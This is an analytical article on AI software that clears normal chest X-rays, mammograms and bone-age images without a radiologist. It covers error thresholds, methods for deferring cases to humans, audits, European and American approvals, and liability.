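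Sensitivity can fall in healthier populations too, because their abnormal X-rays tend to show fewer problems. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* describes a second Danish study, in which software set to an overall sensitivity of 99% recognised all 544 X-rays with at least three noteworthy findings, but only 355 of the 364 (97.5%) with just one. Sensitivity measured in a hospital may therefore be higher than the software would achieve in a screening clinic.

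Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical practice, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low and only two of the 11 studies were prospective. One of those took place at a hospital in Singapore, where 299 of 5,989 cleared X-rays (1 in 20) were abnormal. The other, by Vasilev and colleagues themselves, covered 575,549 screening X-rays in Moscow and reports 290 errors among 315,491 cleared images (about 1 in 1,090).

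The Moscow study also reports a specificity of 100%, which is hard to believe. It would mean that all 260,058 X-rays left to radiologists, 45% of a screening population, were abnormal. The review puts the usual share at 1–20%. The study may have counted an X-ray as abnormal whenever the software flagged it. The result is weak evidence of how often the software sends radiologists X-rays of healthy patients.

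### The price of a looser threshold

Plesner's group examined thresholds in the second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), which included 1,961 patients from four hospitals. This time the reference standard counted an X-ray as "unremarkable" if it was completely normal or had only minor, predefined findings. By that standard, 730 X-rays were unremarkable and 1,231 were "remarkable".

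The researchers used a commercial program outside its approved purpose. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) explains that the vendor rescaled the program's scores for 85 remarkable findings and used the highest as the overall score. The counts of cleared X-rays below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Sensitivity setting | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared | Share of automatic reports that were wrong | Coverage |
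|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 99% | 344 | 12 | 3.4% | 18% |
| 98% | 385 | 24 | 5.9% | 21% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99% to 98% adds only 53 automatic reports, and 12 of them are wrong. At least two of those errors were critical: a tumour that resembled harmless thickening of the lung's lining, and a catheter that had possibly entered the wrong vein. If one miss is as bad as 500 extra readings, the ratio used earlier to illustrate the cost rule, these two errors far outweigh the 53 readings saved.

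At the strictest setting, the software missed only a barely visible fresh rib fracture, which was also missing from the original report. But the researchers set all three thresholds using the same X-rays they used to measure the errors, so a hospital using one of these thresholds would probably get somewhat different results.

### Are the software's misses more serious?

The second Danish study also compared the severity of the software's errors with that of errors in the original reports. The original reports had missed 158 remarkable X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers loosened the software's threshold until it also missed 158. A chest radiologist then graded the misses without knowing whether they came from the software or the original reports. A miss was graded "critical" if the finding called for immediate contact with the patient's doctor, a check that the doctor had already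 acted on it, or an explicit recommendation for follow-up imaging.

| | Software | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | about 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | about 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | about 100 |

The software made about twice as many critical errors, and the difference was statistically significant. Plesner suggests that radiologists benefit from knowing the patient's symptoms. A radiologist who knows that a patient has fallen will look harder at the ribs and may leave an unrelated old scar out of the report.

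The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software, because some of the radiologists' "misses" were probably trivial findings that they chose not to mention. Matching the radiologists' total number of misses also required a threshold that no hospital would use for automatic reports. At a sensitivity of 95.4%, the software made the same number of critical errors as the radiologists' reports, according to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*. At that setting, it would have missed about 57 remarkable X-rays, so roughly a quarter of its misses were critical, compared with about one in 11 of the radiologists'. At the three stricter settings, it made fewer critical errors than the reports.

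### Would patients be safer?

Plesner argues from these results that software could report more than 20% of all X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than the current standard. A hospital using it would not necessarily miss less disease, because at the 98% setting the software would report only the 409 X-rays it cleared. Radiologists would still read the other 1,552 and, other things being equal, miss what they miss now.

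The software reports all of those 409 as normal, so it misses every abnormality they contain. A radiologist could not miss more, so replacing the radiologist with the software either increases the number of missed findings or leaves it unchanged. The tumour in the second Danish study would have been an additional missed finding, because the original report had mentioned it and the patient had gone on to have a CT scan. The critical pneumonia in the first study would not have added to the total, since the radiologist had missed it too.

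A hospital needs to know how many *additional* findings it would miss. Studies that compare software with routine reports help answer this, because they count the abnormalities that a radiologist mentioned and the software cleared. The software cleared nine significant abnormalities among 9,579 X-rays in Finland, 15 among 82,761 in Vadera's comparison, and 31 among 63,083 in the silent trial. For each additional miss, it would have saved about 189 readings in Finland, 683 in Vadera's comparison, and 401 in the silent trial. If a hospital required at least 500 saved readings per miss, only Vadera's result would justify automatic reporting, but that threshold is much too high for a slightly enlarged heart and may be too low for a lung cancer.

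Automatic reports could still benefit patients in other ways. They arrive within seconds, may leave radiologists more time for difficult images, and avoid some false alarms. ChestLink cleared the X-rays of 156 Finnish patients whose radiologist had described an abnormality, and the second reading found nothing significant in 147 of them. Some of those 147 patients may have had further tests that an automatic normal report would have spared them.

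## Handing the remaining cases to people

A person has to handle every image that an AI rejects or defers. Software that clears a fifth of chest X-rays, for example, leaves the other four fifths to radiologists. Deferring a case makes the diagnosis more accurate only if the person does better than the AI would have. A rule that defers whenever the AI is unsure doesn't account for how well the person would do, and the cost rule for thresholds assumed that a radiologist has the same error rate on every kind of image.

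### When both are weak on the same images

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The software is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient would be better off with the software's uncertain answer.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays of three kinds, and its radiologist has time to read 100 of them.

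| | Images | Errors if the AI answers | Errors if the radiologist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 800 | 16 | 24 |
| Shadow partly behind a rib | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Very faint shadow | 100 | 40 | 45 |

The AI is least certain about the very faint shadows, so a rule based on uncertainty sends those to the radiologist. This gives 16 + 30 + 45 = 91 errors, five more than if the AI had answered everything. Sending the shadows behind a rib instead gives 16 + 5 + 40 = 61 errors. Having the radiologist read more images would not help, since reading both difficult groups gives 66 errors and reading all 1,000 images gives 74.

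Even with the best of these choices, the AI answers alone on 100 images and gets 40 wrong, which no hospital should accept. Comparing the AI with a person shows which is more accurate, but both may be too inaccurate to rely on. Those 100 patients need a different test, such as a CT scan.

### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues' method, learning to defer, penalizes the system for the errors a person makes on the cases it hands over. Older methods instead apply a fixed penalty each time the system withholds an answer. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

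Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error rate of the AI and the person together as

$$L = E\big[\,g(x)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y] + (1-g(x))\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\big]$$

As before, *f(x)* is the AI's answer, *g(x)* is 1 if the system issues it and 0 if not, and *y* is the truth. The new symbol *m* is the person's answer, and 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The error rate is lowest if the system defers whenever

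$$P(m=y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_k P(y=k \mid x)$$

The AI should defer a case when the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. If each deferral carries a penalty *c*, the person's chance of being right must exceed that of the AI's best answer by at least *c*. The person may also know things the image does not show, such as the patient's symptoms.

Developers cannot train a network on *L* directly, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore give the network one extra output, "defer", and train it with a smoother loss:

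$$\ell = -\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term rewards the right diagnosis. The second rewards deferral, but only on training images that the person got right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the outputs become

$$p_k = \frac{P(y=k \mid x)}{1+P(m=y \mid x)}, \qquad p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{P(m=y \mid x)}{1+P(m=y \mid x)}$$

If the most likely diagnosis has a probability of 70% and the doctor is right about such images 80% of the time, the system's outputs are 0.39 for that diagnosis and 0.44 for deferring, so it defers.

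A simpler method is to train the AI first, then compare the estimated accuracy of the AI and the doctor on each image. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the doctor is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients and the AI is too simple to handle both. An AI trained on everyone then does badly on both groups, whereas one trained together with the deferral rule can specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the doctor. The specialised AI would, however, be a poor substitute if the doctor were away.

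### CoDoC and the clinicians' past decisions

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a commercial product. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and only learns when to use its answer. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result.

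From these records, CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed among diseased patients whom clinicians caught or missed, and among healthy patients whom they cleared or flagged. If the AI would call an image normal, deferral helps when the clinician would catch a disease and does harm when the clinician would raise a false alarm. With a weight λ on sensitivity and 1 − λ on specificity, deferral at score *z* is worthwhile if

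$$\lambda\,P(z,\text{flagged} \mid \text{diseased}) > (1-\lambda)\,P(z,\text{flagged} \mid \text{healthy})$$

For images the AI would call abnormal, the comparison is between healthy patients clinicians would clear and diseased patients they would miss.

When there are few diseased patients to learn from, many thresholds fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates to choose among them. In an American mammography collection with only 26 cancers to learn from, smoothing worked better on new cases than a plain search for thresholds. With large collections, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

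The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
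| CoDoC with one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The third row is the most convincing because both figures are better than for double reading and readings per woman fall from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the reduction calculated from these figures is about 20%. With the setting in the fourth row, screening would find about 0.5 more cancers and recall about ten more healthy women per 1,000 women screened.

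Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with one reader is more accurate than double reading. At the setting in the last row, it would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. They still call its sensitivity "non-inferior" to the comparisons they tested, because they allow a margin of five percentage points, which is very generous for cancer.

Like the Dutch mammography study, this was a simulation that reused decisions from ordinary work, so it does not show how well clinicians would read a list of deferred cases. Most of the authors worked for Google or its laboratory DeepMind.

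The second test shows that deferral does not always help. At three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, chest X-rays helped determine who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC raised the specificity of three commercial programs by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but a radiologist had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four patients. It did not improve on the two best programs, and it gained almost nothing over them even when the researchers gave it the unfair advantage of learning from the test cases themselves. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying radiologists to read deferred images.

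### Experts who tire and cases that wait

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that several radiologists had read with and without an AI's help. The paper calls this the first evaluation of learning to defer on medical images with real human readings, although CoDoC had already used clinicians' real decisions. Radiologists alone were right 91.9% of the time, the AI alone 92.0%, and radiologists who saw the AI's opinion 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

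Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could also choose whether to show the radiologist the AI's opinion, and it then deferred 38% of cases. But a version that received only the name of the finding, and nothing about the image, did just as well. The system had therefore mainly learned which source to use for each finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, and had not learned to recognise difficult images. The "radiologist" was also an average of several people's readings, because no one person had read enough images.

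Radiologists' accuracy also varies during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system predicts the expert's current accuracy from the time and recent results, and defers less when that prediction is lower. On chest X-rays, the area under the curve rose from 0.79 to 0.84. But the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to distinguish.

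Such a system learns about the expert's performance only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring, it cannot detect whether that performance has recovered. It also creates a record of each radiologist's mistakes, which Mou and colleagues warn an employer could misuse.

Deferral can itself tire the expert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who improves during the first few cases and then gets worse with every further case the system sends. The system plans ahead to send the expert the cases where help is worth most, and it keeps the human workload within set limits. It was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of coverage, including on images of colon tissue and mouse bone, but the experts were again simulated.

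Busy experts also keep patients waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats deferred cases as a queue, so that the cost of one more deferral depends on how many are already waiting. A standard formula shows how steeply this cost can rise. If a radiologist can read μ cases an hour, λ cases arrive each hour, and both vary randomly, the average time from arrival to report is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

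If people can read 24 deferred cases an hour and 20 arrive, the wait is 15 minutes. A slightly more cautious threshold that defers 15% more cases would raise arrivals to 23 an hour and quadruple the wait to an hour.

All these methods need records of experts' decisions, which are expensive to collect. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) presents a method that trains on incomplete records and also controls how work is shared among experts. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) estimates each expert's strengths from as few as 20 labelled images and uses the estimates to generate the missing labels. Its tests used everyday pictures and ten artificial experts. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports a method that requires no training and needs up to 91% fewer expert labels. A hospital with few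 records could start with a method like this, but would still need to test it on its own radiologists.

### From the software to a person

Suppose that at six o'clock on a Friday evening, the software defers the X-ray of the 60-year-old woman with a cough. The hospital needs to have already decided who will read it and by when.

Who should receive a case depends on why the software stopped. Blurred images go back to the radiographer, and unusual anatomy goes to a radiologist. A faint shadow should ideally go to a chest specialist, because a doctor with little experience of chest X-rays may be less accurate than the AI. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes interviews in which 18 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya imagined software that sends X-rays with findings to senior colleagues and normal ones to junior colleagues for checking.

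Software can also put urgent images first. The review cites a hospital where this shortened the average wait for reports on blood clots in the lungs from 60 to 48 minutes. In a simulation, it cut the average wait for reports on collapsed lungs from 80 to 36 minutes, but the longest waits could increase. An urgent image that the AI wrongly ranks as routine can keep falling behind newer arrivals, so every deferred case needs a maximum waiting time.

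If nobody is available to read the image, the record must say so, because a busy doctor could mistake a blank result for a normal one, which is worse than having no software. The hospital could send the image to a radiologist elsewhere, or the treating doctor could read it provisionally, knowing that a specialist has yet to look. Relaxing the AI's threshold until the queue clears would lead to more missed disease among patients who arrive at busy times.

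Handing cases to people is much easier to organise for bone age. Thodberg and colleagues say that BoneXpert rejects about 3% of images in their own practice. The median department in their survey analyses 300 images a year, so at that rate it would have about nine rejections a year, and a radiologist could look at each one the same day.

### Whether to show the AI's answer

If the AI gives a specific reason for stopping, such as "radius outside the picture", the person who receives the case knows what to check without being pointed toward a diagnosis. Whether to show the AI's provisional answer is a harder decision, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see.

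In a mammography experiment described in the review, trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI wrongly downgraded a finding, it misled experts as often as trainees. In a randomised study, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and explaining the predictions did not help.

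This is a particular problem for deferral, because deferred cases are the ones on which the AI is most often wrong. If the trainees' figures applied generally, an AI that was right 95% of the time would lead to an accuracy of

$$0.95 \times 80\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 77\%$$

On deferred cases where the AI was right only 65% of the time, trainees who saw its answer would be right 59% of the time. Trainees who are more accurate than that on their own would do better without seeing the answer.

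Good AI advice helps on average. The review cites a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate scans. With the AI's help, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. But those readers had the AI's help on a whole range of cases, including easy ones.

A sensible compromise is for the radiologist to record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. Some mammography programmes already keep the two opinions separate. In one design, a radiologist reads first, and a second radiologist reads only if the AI disagrees. A simulation on more than 280,000 examinations found that this could avoid up to 87% of second readings without worsening screening results. Several screening sites have used another design, in which the AI checked examinations that two readers had cleared and sent suspicious ones to a third reader. This found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000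 women with few extra recalls.

### A narrow task inside a wider reading

The survey of 97 BoneXpert users shows how radiologists divide the work when the software is reliable. A third (32) let it take over the rating completely, although only about half that number had stopped looking at the images. Forty percent never overruled the program. Sixty percent still looked for signs of other disease, but only 14% wanted to make sure the bone age was right.

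Thodberg and colleagues explain this by separating two tasks that radiologists used to do in one reading. Rating bone age is slow and repetitive, and knowing the child's age or diagnosis can bias the rating. Looking for disease is quick for an experienced radiologist, and knowing the child's history helps. BoneXpert has taken over most of the bone age rating. The share of radiologists who spent more than two minutes on each bone age fell from 86% before they had BoneXpert to 21% afterwards.

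Coverage therefore depends on how one defines the task. BoneXpert may rate bone age by itself in 97% of cases, but it completes no readings by itself in a department where a radiologist still looks at every hand image. A hospital that plans its staffing around the 97% figure will need more radiologist time than it expected.

The division also creates a risk that nobody does the second task. A hormone specialist who receives a bone age directly may assume that a radiologist has seen the image, so Thodberg and colleagues discourage specialists from bypassing the radiologist. Among larger departments, 25% let the program take over, compared with 41% of smaller ones, possibly because larger departments see more children with bone diseases.

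The survey is limited because only 34% of the invited radiologists gave complete answers, and all of them worked in departments that had already bought the program.

### Harder work and fewer normal images

When radiologists no longer see the easiest images, they have fewer to read, but the remaining ones are harder. In the second Danish study of chest X-rays, the 98% setting would have raised the share of remarkable images among those left to radiologists from 63% to 78%.

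The share of reading time saved is also smaller than the share of images removed. If an unremarkable X-ray takes one minute to read and a remarkable one takes three, the same setting would remove 21% of the X-rays but only 10% of the reading time.

Louis Plesner, who led the Danish studies, raises a related worry in Future Medicine's *How should we validate AI models in radiology* (2023). Normal X-rays are the easy ones, so radiologists may find their work more burdensome without them, even when there is less of it. If easy images also give radiologists a rest, removing them could lower accuracy on the difficult ones, but nobody seems to have measured this in a department that uses such software.

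Plesner's other concern is training. Junior radiologists learn what disease looks like partly by seeing how much normal lungs vary, and automatic reporting would remove many of those examples. According to the review, software that marks findings or moves urgent cases to the top of the list has a similar effect, because trainees lose the chance to look at the image without a hint. A department could partly address this by regularly giving trainees cleared X-rays to read before they see the result, though this would use up some of the time the software had saved.

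### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

In an editorial summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue that hospitals should stop trying to make AI and radiologists read the same image together. They think assistive AI has fallen short of expectations because, in Rajpurkar's words, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves."

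One proposal describes three ways to divide work between AI and radiologists. The AI can go first, for example by summarising the patient's records before a radiologist interprets the image. The radiologist can go first and leave the report and follow-up recommendations to the AI. Or the hospital can assign some cases to the AI alone, some to radiologists alone, and the rest to both. A hospital might switch between these arrangements, using one at night and another while teaching.

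The experiments on over-reliance support their diagnosis, but the prostate study shows that assistance can work. Researchers also disagree about how much independence AI should have. According to the 2026 review, a radiologist must supervise every AI-supported activity, which would rule out letting AI handle any case alone. Plesner, by contrast, expects current programs to make a real difference only if they can work without human feedback, because they do not know the patient's history or earlier images.

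Even when the roles are separate, someone still has to decide when to trust the AI. If a hospital allocates the cases, it relies on a threshold that someone has to choose and test, rather than on the radiologist's judgement. Radiologists may still over-rely on the AI in cases that both handle, which are likely to be the difficult ones. An AI that goes first can also mislead the radiologist by leaving something important out of its summary. Rajpurkar and Topol do not report a trial of their framework, and they call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency and patients' outcomes.

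BoneXpert is probably the best existing example of separate roles, but it divides the work by task, while software that reports normal chest X-rays divides it by case. If the chest software misses an abnormality, the patient has to rely on the treating doctor to question the normal report.

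## Approval, staged introduction and monitoring

Even if the software did well in studies, a hospital may send out reports that no radiologist has read only if the software's approval covers that use and the law permits it. Somebody also has to notice if the software starts making more mistakes than it did in the studies.

### How intended use turns gates into legal limits

Regulators approve a medical device for an intended use, which specifies the patients, the images and the device's role. Some of an autonomous system's gates are therefore there to keep it within its approved use. ChestLink, for instance, is not meant to report on patients X-rayed in bed. If someone mislabels a bedside X-ray and the software accepts it, the automatic report falls outside the intended use even if the lungs are normal.

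A program's intended role matters as much as the images it reads. Schalekamp and colleagues could use Lunit's program to pick out normal X-rays because they were doing research, but a hospital that issued reports this way would be using the program for a purpose its manufacturer had not designed it for. In *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024), written for British hospitals, the Royal College of Radiologists treats matching the regulated purpose to the hospital's problem as a key part of introducing any AI. The College also warns that approval does not prove that a product is effective, or worth its cost, in a given hospital.

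In the European Union, a CE mark indicates that a device meets the legal requirements. Each device also has a risk class. Class IIb means medium to high risk, according to MedTech Dive, and class IIa is one step lower. A higher class does not by itself allow software to work alone. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the British health service, lists five fracture programs. All five, including one in class IIb, are decision aids for a professional.

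| Program | Images | Class | Can it issue a result that no clinician checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink | Chest X-rays | IIb | Yes, high-confidence normals |
| Vara | Screening mammograms | IIb | Yes, clearly normal examinations |
| qMSK | X-rays for fractures | IIb | No |
| BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture, TechCare Alert | X-rays for fractures | IIa | No |

In a separate assessment of chest X-ray software for suspected lung cancer, NICE states as a general rule that AI must work alongside a clinician's report unless it has approval for autonomous diagnosis. None of the programs assessed had this approval.

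### Two European approvals

Oxipit announced ChestLink's CE mark in March 2022. According to Oxipit, the certificate is for a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting", a description that mentions neither autonomy nor normal images. The announcement caused some confusion because Oxipit first published the wrong document, a certificate for its quality management system. Hardian Health, the consultancy that produced *Autonomous Radiology AI*, later saw the declaration of conformity and confirmed that it was correct. Hardian would prefer to call the product partly autonomous, which seems fair because the software leaves most X-rays to people.

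On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced a class IIb certification for software that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The certification covers only organised screening programmes, and at least one radiologist still reads every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal. Vara calls it the world's first such approval for breast imaging. The company attributes the approval largely to ATMON, a monitoring system that can switch a clinic back to having radiologists read every examination.

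Vara cites PRAIM, a large German study, as important evidence. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that PRAIM tested a different use from the approved one. Radiologists used the AI as support while reading, and they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the group read without it. They chose when to use it, so the two groups may have differed. PRAIM is good evidence that Vara's software recognises cancers, but much weaker evidence of how many cancers would be missed in mammograms that nobody reads. The Dutch simulation of hybrid reading comes closer to the approved use, but it tested another company's model.

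Vara also presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The Next Web reports that this requirement will apply to medical devices only from August 2, 2028.

### Permission to sell and permission to use

A CE mark lets a company sell its product, but national law can still prevent a hospital from letting it work autonomously. Britain accepts CE marks until June 30, 2028, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. But Nash and colleagues explain that British regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report, which rules out fully automatic reporting. The regulations also define a report as an evaluation that includes the implications for the patient, which software cannot supply if it receives only the image.

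Data protection law gives people the right to opt out of significant decisions made solely by automated processing, and Nash and colleagues think a diagnosis would count. A hospital would therefore need a way to mark a patient's X-ray for human reading before the software issues any result. Many patients might opt out. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

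The United States has gone further in eye screening than in radiology. Its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018, but no program appears to have FDA permission to report X-rays without a radiologist. In April 2026 the agency refused a much smaller step, a manufacturer's request to exempt some programs for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) review, which compares a new device with one already on the market before it can be sold. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* gives the FDA's reasons as variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. Given its doubts about assistive AI, the FDA will probably ask for much more from a company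 that wants to remove the radiologist.

American companies are meanwhile developing software that drafts reports and leaves final approval to a clinician. In June 2026, Aidoc received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up access to a device, for one such program, which drafts chest X-ray reports (Aidoc, 2026).

### Who answers for a wrong report

Nobody has settled who is responsible when software makes a decision about an image that no professional has looked at. Manufacturers' instructions usually make the professional who uses the software responsible for every decision that results, but Nash and colleagues find it difficult to see how that could apply in this case. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital, and Nash and colleagues expect court cases to clarify the matter. Brady and colleagues write that when care falls below the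 accepted standard, liability may extend to the developer and the hospital as well as the clinician.

Liability would probably depend heavily on the details of the case. A hospital that had loosened the threshold or sent images outside the intended use would struggle to blame the manufacturer. A manufacturer that knew its software handled a certain detector badly and told no one would also be in a weak position. The treating doctor may also have ignored obvious symptoms because the report was normal. To sort this out years later, someone would need the image, its score, the threshold and the software version, so a hospital should store all four with every automatic report. Before the first report goes out, it should also agree in writing with the manufacturer on who compensates a patient for an error and who tells them about it.

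### Is it too early?

In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal examinations. In their letter, described in Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued mainly that software tested in one hospital may fail in another because equipment and settings vary so widely, and that there was no reliable way to make sure its performance lasted. The societies wanted assistive AI to spread first, so that its safety could be documented under supervision.

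They did see a place for some autonomous AI, such as software that could look for osteoporosis or emphysema in scans ordered for another reason and send the result to the patient's care team. If the software misses something, the patient is usually no worse off, since nobody was looking for the disease. By contrast, a false normal report removes a reading that the patient would otherwise have had.

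In their 2024 statement with Brady, the societies were less categorical. Besides continuous monitoring, they ask for testing of the AI's accuracy on the hospital's own patients before use and openness with patients about the AI. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which sets out steps for hospitals to follow. It also published the technical design of Assess-AI, a registry that helps hospitals track how their software performs.

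Speakers at the RSNA's meeting in December 2025 debated whether AI should interpret chest X-rays autonomously. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* quotes the radiologist Saurabh Jha, who compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, a data point that no doctor re-verifies. Warren Gefter, also a chest radiologist, replied that AI is not accurate or comprehensive enough for "totally autonomous" interpretation, and that there are no adequate real-time methods for detecting a decline in its performance. In an informal poll reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter. But Gefter also said that AI does well at narrow tasks, such as identifying normal chest X-rays, so respondents who agreed with him could reject software that interprets everything and still accept a product like ChestLink.

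The same applies to the worry about invented findings. Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford, who judged the debate, estimates that 15–20% of AI-written reports contain unsupported statements, and she wants none before AI works alone. A program that can output only "high-confidence normal" or nothing cannot invent a finding such as a hip prosthesis, but it can still call an abnormal image normal.

Jha's comparison is imperfect because radiology has no routine for checking AI like the one laboratories have for their blood analysers. Laboratories regularly run samples with known values through the analysers to see whether they still count correctly.

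The case for introducing automatic reporting now rests mainly on the shortage of radiologists. Nash and colleagues put the British shortfall at 30%, rising to 40% by 2028, with an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. Without an automatic report, those patients have no report for a month. This argument is serious, but automatically reporting normal chest X-rays would close only a small part of the gap. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of imaging examinations, so software that reported a tenth of them would handle about 4% of examinations. It would save a smaller share of radiologists' work, because a normal chest X-ray takes far less time to report than a CT scan.

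Mammography offers larger savings because about 97% of screening examinations are normal and European programmes read each one twice. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace many radiologists if regulation allowed it, for example by reading mammograms first and passing only the abnormal ones to people. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist quoted by Futurism, replied that AI-only reading would immediately cause harm and deaths, though neither man offered evidence for his claim.

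### One hospital where the software missed wrist fractures

The fracture program RBfracture illustrates the ACR and RSNA's objection about varied hospitals well. The study mentioned earlier covered three university hospitals, in Copenhagen, Berlin and Rotterdam, and its patients were consecutive adults with a suspected fracture of a limb or the pelvis. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection* reports that, to set the reference standard, one specialist radiologist reviewed all the X-rays along with the reports and any later CT or MRI scans. A second reader at each hospital reviewed that hospital's cases, and an experienced radiologist settled disagreements.

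The program's overall performance did not differ significantly between the three hospitals, but its sensitivity for wrist and hand fractures was 75% at one hospital and 91–94% at the other two. It would have missed about one in four of these fractures at the first hospital, compared with fewer than one in ten at the others.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since AuntMinnie gives a p-value of 0.004, which would remain significant after correcting for the three body regions the researchers compared. The cause is harder to establish. The X-rays came from Copenhagen in 2018, Berlin in 2021 and Rotterdam in 2022, so the equipment may have differed in age as well as make. Each hospital also had its own second reader, and some may have marked faint fractures more readily than others. Van Der Zwart, Ruitenbeek and colleagues (2025) conclude that hospitals need to validate the program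 locally and may need to adjust it for particular body parts.

No gate that checks one image at a time could have detected this problem. These were wrist X-rays from ordinary patients, and each image may have looked normal for its type. Only counting the misses across many patients revealed the problem. A quick local test could also have missed it, because the overall sensitivity looked fine.

A hospital therefore needs enough fractures in each body region. If a local test found 15 of 20 wrist fractures, the observed 75% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be the 91% seen elsewhere. With 50 wrist fractures, the margin would shrink to 12 points, enough to distinguish 75% from 91%. The study excluded shoulders, hips and knees from this comparison because at least one hospital had too few fractures there.

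### The Birmingham audit of ChestLink

The largest published local test of autonomous software comes from University Hospital Birmingham. Aditya Kale, a radiologist who leads the hospital's audits of medical algorithms, describes it in *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on the website of the software's manufacturer, Oxipit.

Kale's team gathered nearly 200,000 chest X-rays from 2018. About 140,000 fell within ChestLink's intended use, and the software reported just under 15,000 of those as normal. Kale gives this as 10.5% of the workload, counting only the X-rays within the intended use. It is about 7% of all the chest X-rays gathered.

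ChestLink's results disagreed with the original reports at a rate of 4%, which fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed the disagreements. These rates make sense as shares of the automatic reports, with about 590 disagreements at first and 150 after the review. On that basis, about one automatic report in 100 was wrong, though the true rate may be higher because, as in the Finnish study, the radiologist reviewed only the disagreements. Kale relates the 4% to all 140,000 X-rays, but that would mean 5,600 disagreements, more than a third of the automatic reports.

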